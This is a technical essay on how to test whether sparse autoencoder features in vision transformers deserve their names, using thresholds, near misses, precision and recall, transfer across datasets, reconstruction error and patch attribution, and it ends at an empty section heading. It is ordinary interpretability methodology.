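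The researcher also has to decide, before seeing the results, how high an activation must be to count as firing. Counting anything above zero, as Klotz and colleagues do, is lenient for an SAE on patch tokens, because the feature can fire on any of 196 patches in each picture. If a feature fired on one patch in a thousand at random, it would fire somewhere in about 18% of pictures. Real activations cluster in the same pictures, so the true share would be lower, but stray activations on single patches could still distort the results.

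In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions in a transformer's activation space that stand for named concepts. They measured how much a vector's activations on patches with the concept overlap with its activations on patches without it. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the "person" vector was fairly active on the dog, although the picture contained no person. On one dataset, even in the best layer, only about 40% of the patches that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of the patches from pictures without it.

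The strongest activations were much more reliable. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, judging each picture by its most active patches gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all patches. (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.) Including activations below the top 5–10% of those inside the concept made detection worse. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most patches, so it should have less of this background noise than a concept vector, but its weak activations may also be unreliable.

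The researcher can set a sensible threshold using pictures that lack the concept and are not part of the test. They should use the highest activation in each picture, since nearly every picture could contain at least one patch above a level that only 2% of patches exceed. A threshold that one random picture in a thousand exceeds is a reasonable start. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results would make the feature look better than it is.

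### Brazil, Germany and crashes

Stevens and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind on a ViT. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on patch tokens from layer 11 of 12 in a CLIP ViT-B/16, using ImageNet-1K's training images. They trained a second SAE with the same number of features on the same layer of a DINOv2 backbone of the same size class, using the same images.

Four CLIP features appear in their figures with test pictures.

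| CLIP feature | Fires on | Does not fire on | Test pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6909, "Brazil" | Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag, the paving at Copacabana Beach | Machu Picchu, the Argentinian flag | 6 |
| 13871, "Germany" | the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols | the Belgian flag | 5 |
| 7622, "United States of America" | American symbols, including a portrait of George Washington | a portrait of Louis XIV | 5 |
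| 20652, "crash" | car crashes, plane crashes, cartoon crashes, damaged metal | no near misses shown | 5 |

ImageNet has no class for any country, so these features are like Fry's Italy feature, except that someone found pictures of the country. A skyline, a flag and a patterned pavement have little in common visually. The obvious link between them is Brazil, and it is hard to think of a colour or texture that all three share.

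Some of the near misses are well chosen. The Belgian flag has the same colours as the German flag but in vertical rather than horizontal stripes, so a feature for black, red and yellow together should fire on both. The Argentinian flag and Machu Picchu are evidence that the Brazil feature does not respond to flags or South American landmarks in general.

Feature 6909 could still represent something other than Brazil. Jamaica's flag is also largely green and yellow, Rossio Square in Lisbon has a wave-patterned pavement much like Copacabana's, and Cape Town also lies between mountains and the sea. If the feature did not activate on images of any of the three, the case for "Brazil" would be much stronger. If it activated on the Lisbon pavement, it might represent that pattern, or perhaps the Portuguese-speaking world.

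The crash feature has the most interesting range, since it fires on cartoons as well as photographs. Stevens and colleagues describe it as a "truly abstract representation" of accidents. That may be correct, but a feature for damaged metal, photographed or drawn, would explain the same pictures, and the list of things it fires on includes "generally damaged metal". The published pictures include no near misses, so they test only whether the feature fires on crashes. A crushed drink can or a scrapyard would test whether it fires on damaged metal without an accident, and a skier tumbling down a slope would test whether it fires on an accident without damaged metal.

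Stevens and colleagues also looked for a crash feature in DINOv2's dictionary. The closest one, labelled 9672 in the figure and 9762 in its caption, did not fire reliably on all five pictures, and its top ImageNet examples did not show crashes. They say DINOv2's features split the crash pictures among several simpler visual patterns, such as crumpled metal in photographs. They found no DINOv2 feature for a country either, although one candidate fired on Brazil.

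### The lamps

That candidate, DINOv2 feature 9823, fired on Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet examples were lamps, so Stevens and colleagues concluded that it does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols.

They are probably right, but the lamps are weaker evidence than they seem. ImageNet has classes for table lamps and lampshades but none for Brazil, so the lamps may only be stand-ins, like the dolphins and dinosaurs at the top of the heron neurons' rankings. Fry's Italy feature would have been labelled an ambulance feature under the rule applied to 9823. The figure also omits the top ImageNet examples for CLIP feature 6909, so readers cannot check whether those are more clearly related to Brazil than the lamps are.

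Still, the lamps are some evidence that 9823 does not represent Brazil. ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs must include some taken in Brazil, and lamps ranked above all of them. The lamps also have no apparent link to Brazil, whereas Fry's ambulances had Italian lettering on their sides. If 9823 represented Brazil, at least a few of its top examples would probably show a football shirt or a beach.

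Comparing activations would largely settle the matter. If the strongest lamp activated 9823 at 12 and the Rio picture at 2, the Brazilian pictures would be weak activations of a lamp feature. If the numbers were reversed, the lamps would seem to be weak activations that ranked highly only because the probe set lacks better matches. If both reached 12, the feature would be polysemantic or would represent something that lamps and the Brazilian pictures share, perhaps a shape. Stevens and colleagues don't report these numbers, or how 9823 responds to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. If it fired on both, "Brazil" would be a poor name regardless of what the lamps meant.

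Top examples that do not fit a feature's name are known errors, and success on any number of instances of the named concept cannot cancel them. If these examples activate the feature about as strongly as the instances do, they should take precedence over a test that contains only instances. The test should take precedence when the probe set contains few or no examples of the concept, the new instances activate the feature more strongly than anything in the probe set, and the near misses do not activate it. Of these conditions, only the shortage of Brazilian pictures in ImageNet is reasonably clear for feature 9823.

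### How much 21 pictures can establish

Stevens and colleagues test the four CLIP features on 21 pictures in total and do not report the share of all images on which each feature fires. This omission matters a lot because a search through a large dictionary can find features that fit the test pictures well by chance.

Suppose every feature fired at random on one picture in ten. The chance that a given feature would fire on four Brazilian pictures and stay silent on two near misses would be 0.1⁴ × 0.9², or about 1 in 12,000. Among 24,576 features, about two would pass this test by luck. If every feature fired on one picture in a hundred, the expected number would be about 0.0002, so a single success would be strong evidence. Real features do not fire at random, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why six pictures can be convincing for a feature that rarely fires and nearly useless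 for one that fires often.

Using new pictures for the final test removes most of this problem. To find features, Stevens and colleagues highlight patches in a picture, add up each feature's activations over those patches and list the features with the highest totals. A feature found this way is bound to fire on the picture used to find it, so it has to be tested on others.

Stevens and colleagues also picked the four features by hand, and they chose the SAE's sparsity weight and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features. That is a reasonable way to find good examples, but we can infer little from these four about the other 24,572 features.

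The comparison with DINOv2 is also biased towards CLIP, because Stevens and colleagues took pictures on which a CLIP feature had succeeded and looked for a DINOv2 feature that matched them. Even if the two dictionaries were equally good but divided images into different concepts, CLIP would do better in most comparisons set up this way. A fair comparison would also start from DINOv2's best features and look for counterparts in CLIP. The SAE on DINOv2 may also have split the concept of a crash among several features. The difference between the backbones may well be real, but that wouldn't establish that CLIP's training on captions explains it.

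Elsewhere in the paper, Stevens and colleagues switch a feature off and watch the model's predictions change. This tests how the feature affects the model, but not which images activate the feature.

### A worked count

In a hypothetical test of a school bus feature, a researcher gathers 40 school bus images in four styles and 40 images of similar things that aren't school buses, and sets the threshold in advance.

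| Group | Pictures | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 10 |
| Paintings | 10 | 8 |
| Toys | 10 | 7 |
| Line drawings | 10 | 5 |
| Near misses | 40 | 4 |

The feature fires on 30 of 40 instances, so its recall is 75%. With so few pictures, the 95% interval is wide, from about 60% to 86%. For line drawings alone it runs from 24% to 76%, so we can conclude little more than that the feature probably misses some of them.

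Overall recall also depends on the mix of styles the researcher chose. With 37 photographs and one picture in each of the other styles, the same feature's recall would be about 97%. Reporting recall separately for each style avoids this problem. In this example, "fires on photographs of school buses, and on about half of line drawings" is a better summary than "75%".

The four errors among the near misses are also worth checking for a pattern. If the 40 near misses include ten yellow diggers and all four errors are diggers, the feature fires on 40% of the diggers and none of the other 30 images, which suggests it needs a broader name. Four errors scattered among taxis, vans and lorries would be harder to interpret.

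A feature can have low recall even when its top examples all show the same concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this for language models on a much larger scale. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature and had it write ten similar ones. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. The method doesn't require naming the feature, so a bad name can't explain why a new text fails to activate it.

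Most of the 1,347 features that an automatic score rated as highly interpretable fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures. In a blind test, people judged 62 of the texts that had failed to activate the feature being tested and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real texts that did activate it.

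Average recall was lower for larger SAEs, at 85–87% with about a million features compared with 92–94% with about 65,000. Absorption would produce this pattern, although Tian and colleagues did not show that it was the cause.

These figures are probably a best case for vision. The new texts closely resembled the old ones, whereas a line drawing of a bus looks very different from a photograph. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when their texts were shortened, which removed 79% of features in the largest dictionaries. A similar study of a ViT would be worthwhile, and could use an image generator in place of the language model.

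### Why the test also needs random images

In the invented test, the feature fires on 34 pictures, 30 of which show school buses, so its precision is 88%. But precision depends on how common school buses are among the pictures tested, and here they make up half.

Suppose that in the images the researcher cares about, one in 1,000 shows a school bus, and that the feature fires on 0.1% of the others. If recall is still 75%, a million images give these counts:

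| | Images | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | 1,000 | 750 |
| No school bus | 999,000 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,749 |

Only 750 of the 1,749 images on which the feature fires show a school bus, so precision is about 43%.

The researcher cannot estimate the 0.1% from the near misses, having chosen them because they were likely to cause errors. The feature fired on 10% of them, and if it fired on 10% of all other images, precision would be below 1%. Near misses help researchers find out what kind of mistakes a feature makes, but they need random images to measure how often it makes them.

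An efficient way to do this is to run the feature on a million unlabelled images, which needs only computing time, and then label 100 images drawn at random from those on which it fires. In this example, about 43 of them would show school buses, give or take roughly 10. Labelling a plain random sample would be much less efficient, because a thousand images would contain one school bus on average, and there is a 37% chance that the feature would not fire falsely on any of them.

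A stricter threshold may help. If it lowered recall from 75% to 60% but cut false firings from 0.1% to 0.01%, precision would rise to 86%. The right threshold depends on what the researcher wants the feature for, so it is best to report results at several.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this for whole dictionaries of vision features. It uses 50 training images per category to select the one or five features that best pick out that category, then tests how well they distinguish new images of the category from every image in the other categories. In ImageNet's validation set, each class makes up one image in 1,000, as in the example above. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A feature that fired at random would score about 0.001 on an ImageNet class, so a feature can't score well just by being inactive on most images. But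 ImageNet's mix of images is also artificial, and the same feature could have very different precision on street scenes.

The 57 or so wrong images in the labelled hundred are worth sorting by subject. If 50 of them show diggers and yellow lorries, the name "school bus" is too narrow, and the researcher should repeat the test with "large yellow vehicle" and new images.

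## Carrying features to other datasets

Choosing pictures by hand works for a few features, but a dictionary may have 50,000. To test many features at once, a researcher can train an SAE on one dataset, freeze it together with the backbone, and run it on other existing datasets. The researcher then ranks the images in each dataset by how strongly they activate each feature, and checks whether the top images for a feature show the same thing in every dataset.

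The feature names also have to stay the same across datasets, because if researchers rename a feature after looking at each new dataset, nearly every feature will appear to transfer.

### PatchSAE on flowers, pets and food

Hyesu Lim and colleagues make the broadest claim of this kind in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, which introduced PatchSAE. They trained its 49,152 features on ImageNet alone, using all the tokens from layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16. They say that a feature retrieves a consistent concept from other datasets that contain it. If a dataset lacks the concept, the feature's average activation is low, the retrieved images are uninterpretable, or both.

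The first example is a pair of pictures from ImageNet's "hen" class that differ in style and background. Among the ten most active features for each picture, one fired on both, and its heat map covered the hen each time. Others, such as a feature for yellow and one for netting, fired on only one picture. The hen feature therefore fired despite the change of setting in this pair, but the SAE's training data included about 1,300 photographs of hens.

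In the appendix, Hyesu Lim and colleagues showed the top four images for two features, one for Christmas and one for hockey or skating, from ImageNet and from collections of flowers, everyday objects, pets and food. The Christmas feature retrieved Christmas objects and styles. The hockey feature had a low average activation on the flowers and pets, and its top images there had no clear connection with hockey.

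The feature's average activation was higher on the food photographs. One of the top four images had a hockey game in the background, and another showed a video game character on roller skates. This is the most persuasive example in the appendix because the feature activated on hockey even in a food dataset, where hockey is unlikely to appear.

A second figure shows the most representative feature of each of seven datasets, with one image from every dataset for each feature. Together the two figures contain 89 pictures and cover at most nine features. For the Christmas and hockey features, the appendix also gives the firing rate, average activation and label entropy on each dataset. It doesn't report how many of the 49,152 features keep their meaning across datasets, so the general claim rests on examples.

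The claim as worded is also hard to refute. If a feature retrieves puzzling images, the dataset may lack the concept, or the feature may mean something else there. A better test would use labels or captions to decide which datasets contain Christmas scenes before anyone looks at the feature's rankings.

Hyesu Lim and colleagues took measurements on 11 datasets, but they didn't test whether a feature keeps the same meaning from one dataset to another. They found the features that fired most often for each class, switched features on or off, and measured how well CLIP classified the images. The features chosen for each class affected classification much more than randomly chosen ones. The researchers chose these features separately for each dataset, using its own training images, so a feature that meant snow in one dataset and white fur in another could have done equally well.

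EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, stood out in a comparison of CLIP with MaPLe, a version of CLIP that adds learned tokens and leaves the original weights alone. On ImageNet, an average of 11.05 features per class were highly active in both models, and only 0.12 became highly active after the adaptation. On EuroSAT, the figures were 6.9 and 4.1. Many of the features that MaPLe used for satellite images were already in the dictionary, but ordinary CLIP had not activated them strongly. This comparison changes the model rather than the images, but it still suggests that an ImageNet dictionary may be less dependable on pictures taken from above.

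### Classifying with the whole dictionary

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet using the final image vectors of DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet. For each backbone, they then trained one linear classifier on the original vectors and another on the SAE's features, again using only ImageNet's training photographs. They tested both classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and on four other datasets with the same labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

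| | ImageNet | New photographs (V2) | Sketches | Adversarial photographs (A) | Artistic renditions (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 + SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP + SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet + SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

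In Olson and colleagues' tests, SAE features do better than the original vectors on new photographs and sketches with both DINOv2 and CLIP, but not on average across the four shifted collections. Average accuracy falls from 67.6% to 66.7% for DINOv2 and from 55.8% to 55.4% for CLIP. The largest change in the table is DINOv2's drop of almost nine points on artistic renditions. Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features do better on shifted data, but they say that more tuning might have improved the baselines, and some of the gains are under a point.

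They also list four methods that adapt a pretrained model to ImageNet by further training. All four beat DINOv2 with the SAE on the renditions, scoring between 69.8% and 77.1%, but do worse on ImageNet itself.

The table doesn't show why the two collections differ. An SAE trained on photographs may lack directions that matter for paintings and cartoons, which could explain the drop. But that doesn't explain why accuracy rose slightly on sketches, which look no more like photographs than paintings do.

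A classifier like this can transfer well even when individual features change meaning, because it adds up thousands of them. In the invented example below, someone has named feature A "school bus" based on photographs. Feature B responds to rows of windows, and feature C to spouts. The classifier scores "bus" as A + B and "teapot" as 3 × C, then picks the higher score.

| Picture | A | B | C | Bus score | Teapot score |
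|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bus | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Photograph of a teapot | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Sketch of a bus | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sketch of a teapot | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The classifier labels all four pictures correctly, but in the sketches feature A activates on the teapot and not on the bus, perhaps because of the shading. Accuracy can also fall while every feature keeps its meaning. For example, a classifier that relies on a feature for yellow paint will do badly on pencil sketches, where that feature correctly stays inactive.

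### Whole branches of WordNet

Olson and colleagues also looked at features one at a time, using the WordNet hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes. For each feature, they listed the classes on which it fires and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. A feature's coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes on which it fires:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes on which the feature fires}}{\text{all ImageNet classes in the smallest shared category}}$$

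ImageNet has two whale classes, the orca and the grey whale. A feature that fires only on these two has a coverage of 2/2 = 1. If it also fires on dugongs, the smallest shared category becomes aquatic mammals, which adds sea lions, and coverage falls to 3/4. If it instead fires on the two whales and toasters, the shared category contains nearly all 1,000 classes, and coverage falls to about 0.003. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a single stray class may lower the score too much.

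Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of the same number of random directions. None of the 61,440 original dimensions did, although about 60 would have at the SAE's rate. The 479 may include features that fire on a single class, which automatically have a coverage of 1. But layer 36 alone had 90 features that fired on several classes and covered their category completely. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and a single category for sharks and rays.

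These features are good evidence that some features should have names broader than a single class. They make up at most one in a thousand features in the dictionary, but many useful features, such as those for colours or countries, cannot pass the test because they have no branch in WordNet. The test also doesn't measure transfer to other datasets. It measures how features group ImageNet's own classes, so a whale feature with perfect coverage might still not activate on a woodcut of a whale.

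### Whether the names still fit

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested more directly whether feature names fit shifted images. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features on several layers of a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet images. They had GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, name each feature from the ImageNet images that activated it most. They then showed GPT-5.5 other images, each with the names of its three most active features per layer, and asked whether each name could apply to the image.

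The test used 200 ImageNet images and two sets of 200 images from other collections. One set showed subjects outside ImageNet's classes, including handwritten digits and medical images. The other showed ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar forms, such as corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. The features' names fitted the ImageNet images more often than the images in either of the other sets, and the gap was larger in later layers.

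The result for unfamiliar subjects partly follows from the method. These SAEs keep 128 or 384 features active for every input, so a handwritten digit has three most active features even if no feature in the dictionary fits it. The result for familiar classes is more informative because the SAEs could have learned those concepts. GPT-5.5 had instructions to reject a name only if it clearly didn't fit, so strict marking is unlikely to explain the gap. But heavy blur or noise could have made the judging harder. The scores are averages over features, so a few features failing badly could produce the same score as many drifting slightly.

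In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) show more clearly what happens to individual features. They trained a TopK SAE on a ViT's class token and found the features with the highest average activation for each ImageNet class. They then looked at wildlife photographs from iNaturalist that the ViT had wrongly classified as plant pots. These images activated the plant pot features but hardly activated the rosehip features. They activated the plant pot features more weakly than images of real plant pots did, and the activation was spread more evenly over the features.

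Some of this follows from how Oh and colleagues chose the images. The ViT classifies an image from its class token, so anything it mistakes for a plant pot probably has some of the same features. The weaker activation is more useful to someone naming features. A feature called "plant pot" may fire on plants with no pot, and a threshold set on ImageNet could remove many of these errors. The threshold could also remove correct but weak activations on drawings of plant pots, so it needs checking on each dataset.

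### What an ImageNet dictionary leaves out

A feature can only transfer if the dictionary contains it, and a 2024 result suggests that ImageNet dictionaries leave a lot out. Hugo Fry replaced CLIP's vector with the SAE's reconstruction and measured CLIP's training loss on ImageNet, using captions of the form "A photo of a hen". The loss fell from 1.895 to 1.775, even though the reconstruction explained only 86% of the variance.

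A commenter suggested, and Fry agreed, that CLIP's vectors contain directions that are useful for the web images in its training data but not for ImageNet. An SAE trained on ImageNet would be unlikely to learn these directions, so its reconstruction would leave out variation that only interferes when CLIP matches ImageNet pictures to ImageNet labels.

Hyesu Lim and colleagues repeated Fry's set-up and saw a similar fall in loss, from 1.859 to 1.702. They also trained an SAE without the sparsity penalty, which reconstructed the vectors almost perfectly. With that SAE, the loss barely changed, from 1.927 to 1.926. This supports the idea that the sparse SAE lowers the loss by leaving information out, but it doesn't show that the omitted information would be useful elsewhere.

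Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, found the same effect in some layers of CLIP and of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. For one set of class-token SAEs on CLIP, the effect grew stronger in later layers. They suggest that the SAE removes noise, but say the mechanism remains unclear. The two explanations are compatible, since a direction unused on ImageNet would count as noise there. Testing whether it is noise everywhere would require inserting the same SAE and measuring the loss on a broad sample of web images, where the loss should rise if the commenter was right.

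Even on ImageNet, a lower loss doesn't mean that the SAE improves CLIP. Hyesu Lim and colleagues report that an SAE with PatchSAE's settings lowered the loss from 1.962 to 1.885, but replacing CLIP's vectors with PatchSAE's reconstructions lowered classification accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. The two tests used different captions, which may partly explain the conflicting results. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because CLIP only has to match pictures and captions within a batch to achieve a low loss, but has to choose among all 1,000 classes to classify a picture. An SAE that loses the distinctions between similar dog breeds could therefore achieve a low loss and still classify poorly.

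Missing directions could also explain some of the odd features that fire on unfamiliar images. If the dictionary has no feature for ploughed fields seen from a satellite, the SAE has to reconstruct their activations from other features, perhaps those for corduroy and lawns. The corduroy feature would then seem to have changed meaning only because the dictionary lacks a better match.

Fry thought many of the SAE's limitations came from ImageNet and wanted to train on a much larger collection. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a project, with eight SAEs on different layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14. The CLIP model was trained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned web images, and each SAE was trained on 4.5 million of them. That is about 3.5 times as many images as ImageNet has, and they are far more varied. Each SAE has 65,536 features, the same number as Fry's, but was trained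 on all 257 tokens of each image rather than the class token alone.

Training on web images should let the dictionary learn more of what the backbone represents. This is plausible, but the project didn't compare its SAEs with any trained on ImageNet, and it published only preliminary findings, such as that layer 20 seemed to have the clearest features. A fair comparison would train two SAEs on the same backbone, one with ImageNet images and one with the same number of web images, and test both on several other datasets. Even 4.5 million images are only about 0.2% of LAION-2B, so rare concepts would probably still be missing.

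There is better evidence that narrow training data limits a dictionary. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on COCO's everyday scenes and on a collection of bird photographs. Larger dictionaries kept reducing the reconstruction error on unseen images for COCO but not for the birds, which Klotz and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Beyond some size, the extra features seem to fit details of particular training photographs, so they would probably not transfer to other datasets.

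An SAE trained on a narrow dataset can still be useful for a specific task. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses general SAEs trained on ImageNet and separate SAEs trained on faces and on a dataset of birds against land and water backgrounds. A feature from the face SAE may be more precise than any from the ImageNet SAEs, but the evidence for its label comes only from faces.

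### Reconstruction on unfamiliar data

Reconstruction error is the simplest sign that a dictionary doesn't suit a dataset. Ro and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance unexplained, which in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector of the dataset. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means that the SAE does no better than using the average vector every time. On ImageNet's validation images, their SAEs score 0.10 for CLIP's ViT-B/16, 0.18 for its ViT-L/14 and 0.04 for DINOv2's Base model. Since the normal level varies so much, a researcher should compare a new dataset with the same SAE's own score on ImageNet.

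FVU divides the average squared error by the variance, so it can be higher on a new dataset even if the SAE's errors are no larger. Suppose the average squared error is 10 on both ImageNet and a set of sketches, but the variance is 100 on ImageNet and only 40 on the sketches, because the sketches look alike. FVU then rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Reporting the average squared error as well would show that the errors had not grown.

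Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain geometrically why error rises. A model's vectors on any one dataset lie mostly along a limited number of directions, and new data can rotate these away from the directions the dictionary learned. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the training vectors all lie along (1, 0), the dictionary has only that direction, and the new vectors lie along (0.8, 0.6). The dictionary can reproduce the 0.8 component but not the 0.6 component, so it loses 0.6² = 36% of each new vector's squared length. Lim, Kim and colleagues prove that the avoidable error grows roughly with the square of the gap between the two sets of directions.

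They also propose a repair that needs only about 2,000 unlabelled vectors from the new data. It rotates the decoder's directions towards the new data and then refits them, leaving the encoder unchanged. This improved reconstructions for small language models on most of the new kinds of text they tried, but they did not test it on ViTs. It would also do little to make a feature's name more accurate, because the unchanged encoder means each feature still fires on exactly the same images, including any sketches that don't match its name.

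Two studies from 2026 keep the SAE frozen and change the backbone. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP and then applied it to versions of CLIP that had been trained further.

| Version of CLIP | FVU | Share of original features preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary further training | 1.28 | 19% |
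| Average of original and further-trained weights | 0.65 | 43% |
| Further training with a penalty on changes to the vectors | 0.23 | 67% |

The old dictionary is useless after ordinary further training. The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on reconstruction error alone, because the error hardly changes even though a third of the original features are gone. The error could likewise be low on a new dataset even if different features fire.

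*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* changes both the model and the images. It applies an SAE trained on ordinary CLIP to versions adapted with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. The old SAE's reconstruction error, its sparsity and the link between its features and the classes all got worse as the new images got further from ImageNet. Training a new SAE on the adapted model recovered much of the loss, but it produces a new dictionary, whose features need new names.

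*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a contrary result for a system that converts image vectors into a form that a language model can read and then applies the language model's own SAE. On 500 sketches, paintings, infographics and pieces of clip art, reconstruction error, sparsity and the rate at which features matched the expected concepts stayed close to their levels on ordinary photographs. However, the SAE was trained on text, so its features were never fitted to photographs. The result is encouraging about the vision encoder, but it is weaker evidence about how an SAE trained on ImageNet would generalise.

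### What to record for each dataset

Reconstruction error must be accompanied by two measurements of the feature itself: how often it fires and what appears in the images it fires on. Here are invented results for a school bus feature on three datasets of 50,000 images each.

| | ImageNet validation | Sketches | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Images that show a school bus | 50 | 50 | 0 |
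| Images on which the feature fires | 60 | 25 | 1,500 |
| Of those, images that show a school bus | 46 | 20 | 0 |

Precision is similar on ImageNet (77%) and the sketches (80%), but recall falls from 92% to 40%. The feature's name still fits, but the feature misses most of the bus sketches. A grid of its top sketches would have shown only buses and hidden the drop in recall.

The first warning is that the feature fires on 3% of the satellite images, which contain no school buses, compared with 0.12% of ImageNet. Researchers have to look at individual features to see this, because a TopK SAE has the same number of active features on every dataset by design. Scores based on top examples can miss this kind of broad firing. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* proposes a score that penalises it.

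Suppose a random sample of the 1,500 images shows mostly ploughed fields. The high reconstruction error suggests that the dictionary has no good match for them, but the feature may also have always responded to parallel stripes. Running it on ImageNet's photographs of striped objects would help test this. If it fires on those too, the label "school bus" was already wrong before the SAE was used on satellite images.

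## Finding what in the image makes the feature fire

In a vision transformer, the patch where a feature fires is not always the patch that makes it fire, so a heat map of the feature's activations may not show what it responds to. For example, if a school bus feature fires on the furrows in a satellite photograph of ploughed fields, the heat map alone is not enough to conclude that the feature responds to stripes.

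By the end of layer 11, attention has mixed information between patches eleven times. Suppose a patch of bare floor has a product of 6 with a feature's encoder row, of which 5 came through attention from a patch showing spilled pills and only 1 came from the floor itself. The heat map would be bright on the floor, and someone relying on it might name the feature after flooring.

### Tracing an activation back to the picture

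The numbers above are invented, but Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature much like this, which they named "despair". In their example, it was most active on a patch of background floor, and their method traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

The method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), takes one feature's activation on one image as the thing to explain. It works backwards through the SAE's encoder and the transformer, and gives each input patch $p$ a score $A$ for its contribution to the activation of feature $k$ on image $I$. Together the scores form what Han and colleagues call the feature's effective receptive field on that image:

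$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{\, (p,\; A(p \mid f_k, I)) : p \in I \,\}.$$

Several existing techniques can compute the scores. AttnLRP, which worked best, starts with the activation and works back through the layers to the image, dividing the activation among each layer's inputs according to how much each contributed. It follows the links that attention makes between patches. Han and colleagues also tried three other methods. One uses plain gradients, another adds up gradients between a baseline image and the real one, and the third, KernelSHAP, hides many combinations of patches to estimate each patch's share.

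They checked the scores with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds the original's patches back, starting with the most important. If the ranking is good, the feature's activation should recover after a few patches. Here are invented results for a feature whose activation is 8 on the full image.

| Share of patches inserted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
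| Activation, patches ranked by attribution | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Activation, patches ranked by heat map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The usual summary is the area under each curve, which is 0.78 of the maximum for the attribution ranking and 0.375 for the heat map.

Han and colleagues ran the test on SAEs for the layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14, training each SAE on 500 million ImageNet patches. Across the layers, ranking patches by attribution recovered the activations far better than ranking them by heat map. Attribution was modestly better even for features that fire on the object they represent. A few patches on a blank background look unlike anything in CLIP's training data, which may distort the activations. But this problem affects both rankings, so the comparison is probably fair.

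### Pills, frowns and roaring faces

According to Han and colleagues, the despair feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. They also describe a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, although its heat map might suggest that the mouth alone is enough.

An attribution map can show that both the pills and the frowning face contributed, but not whether the feature needs both. Suppose one feature's activation is 8 when the pills and the frowning face appear together and 0 when either appears alone. Another feature's activation is 8 when either or both appear. For a picture with both, the Shapley value (the quantity that KernelSHAP estimates) is 4 for the pills and 4 for the face for either feature. Telling the two features apart requires pictures of pills without a face and pictures of a frowning face without pills.

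The attribution also makes the name "despair" less certain. A feature that needs both pills and a frown might represent despair, a medical emergency, an overdose, or just pills and a frown in the same picture. A picture of a mourner at a graveside would be a good test because it shows despair without pills. If the feature didn't fire, it would need a narrower name, however abstract its top examples looked.

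*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) develops the same approach under a slightly different name, Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. It describes the result as "attributional evidence" and calls the receptive field "instance-specific". I think both terms are more accurate than "causal", because each map divides one activation among the parts of one image and does not predict anything about other images.

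### How common such features are

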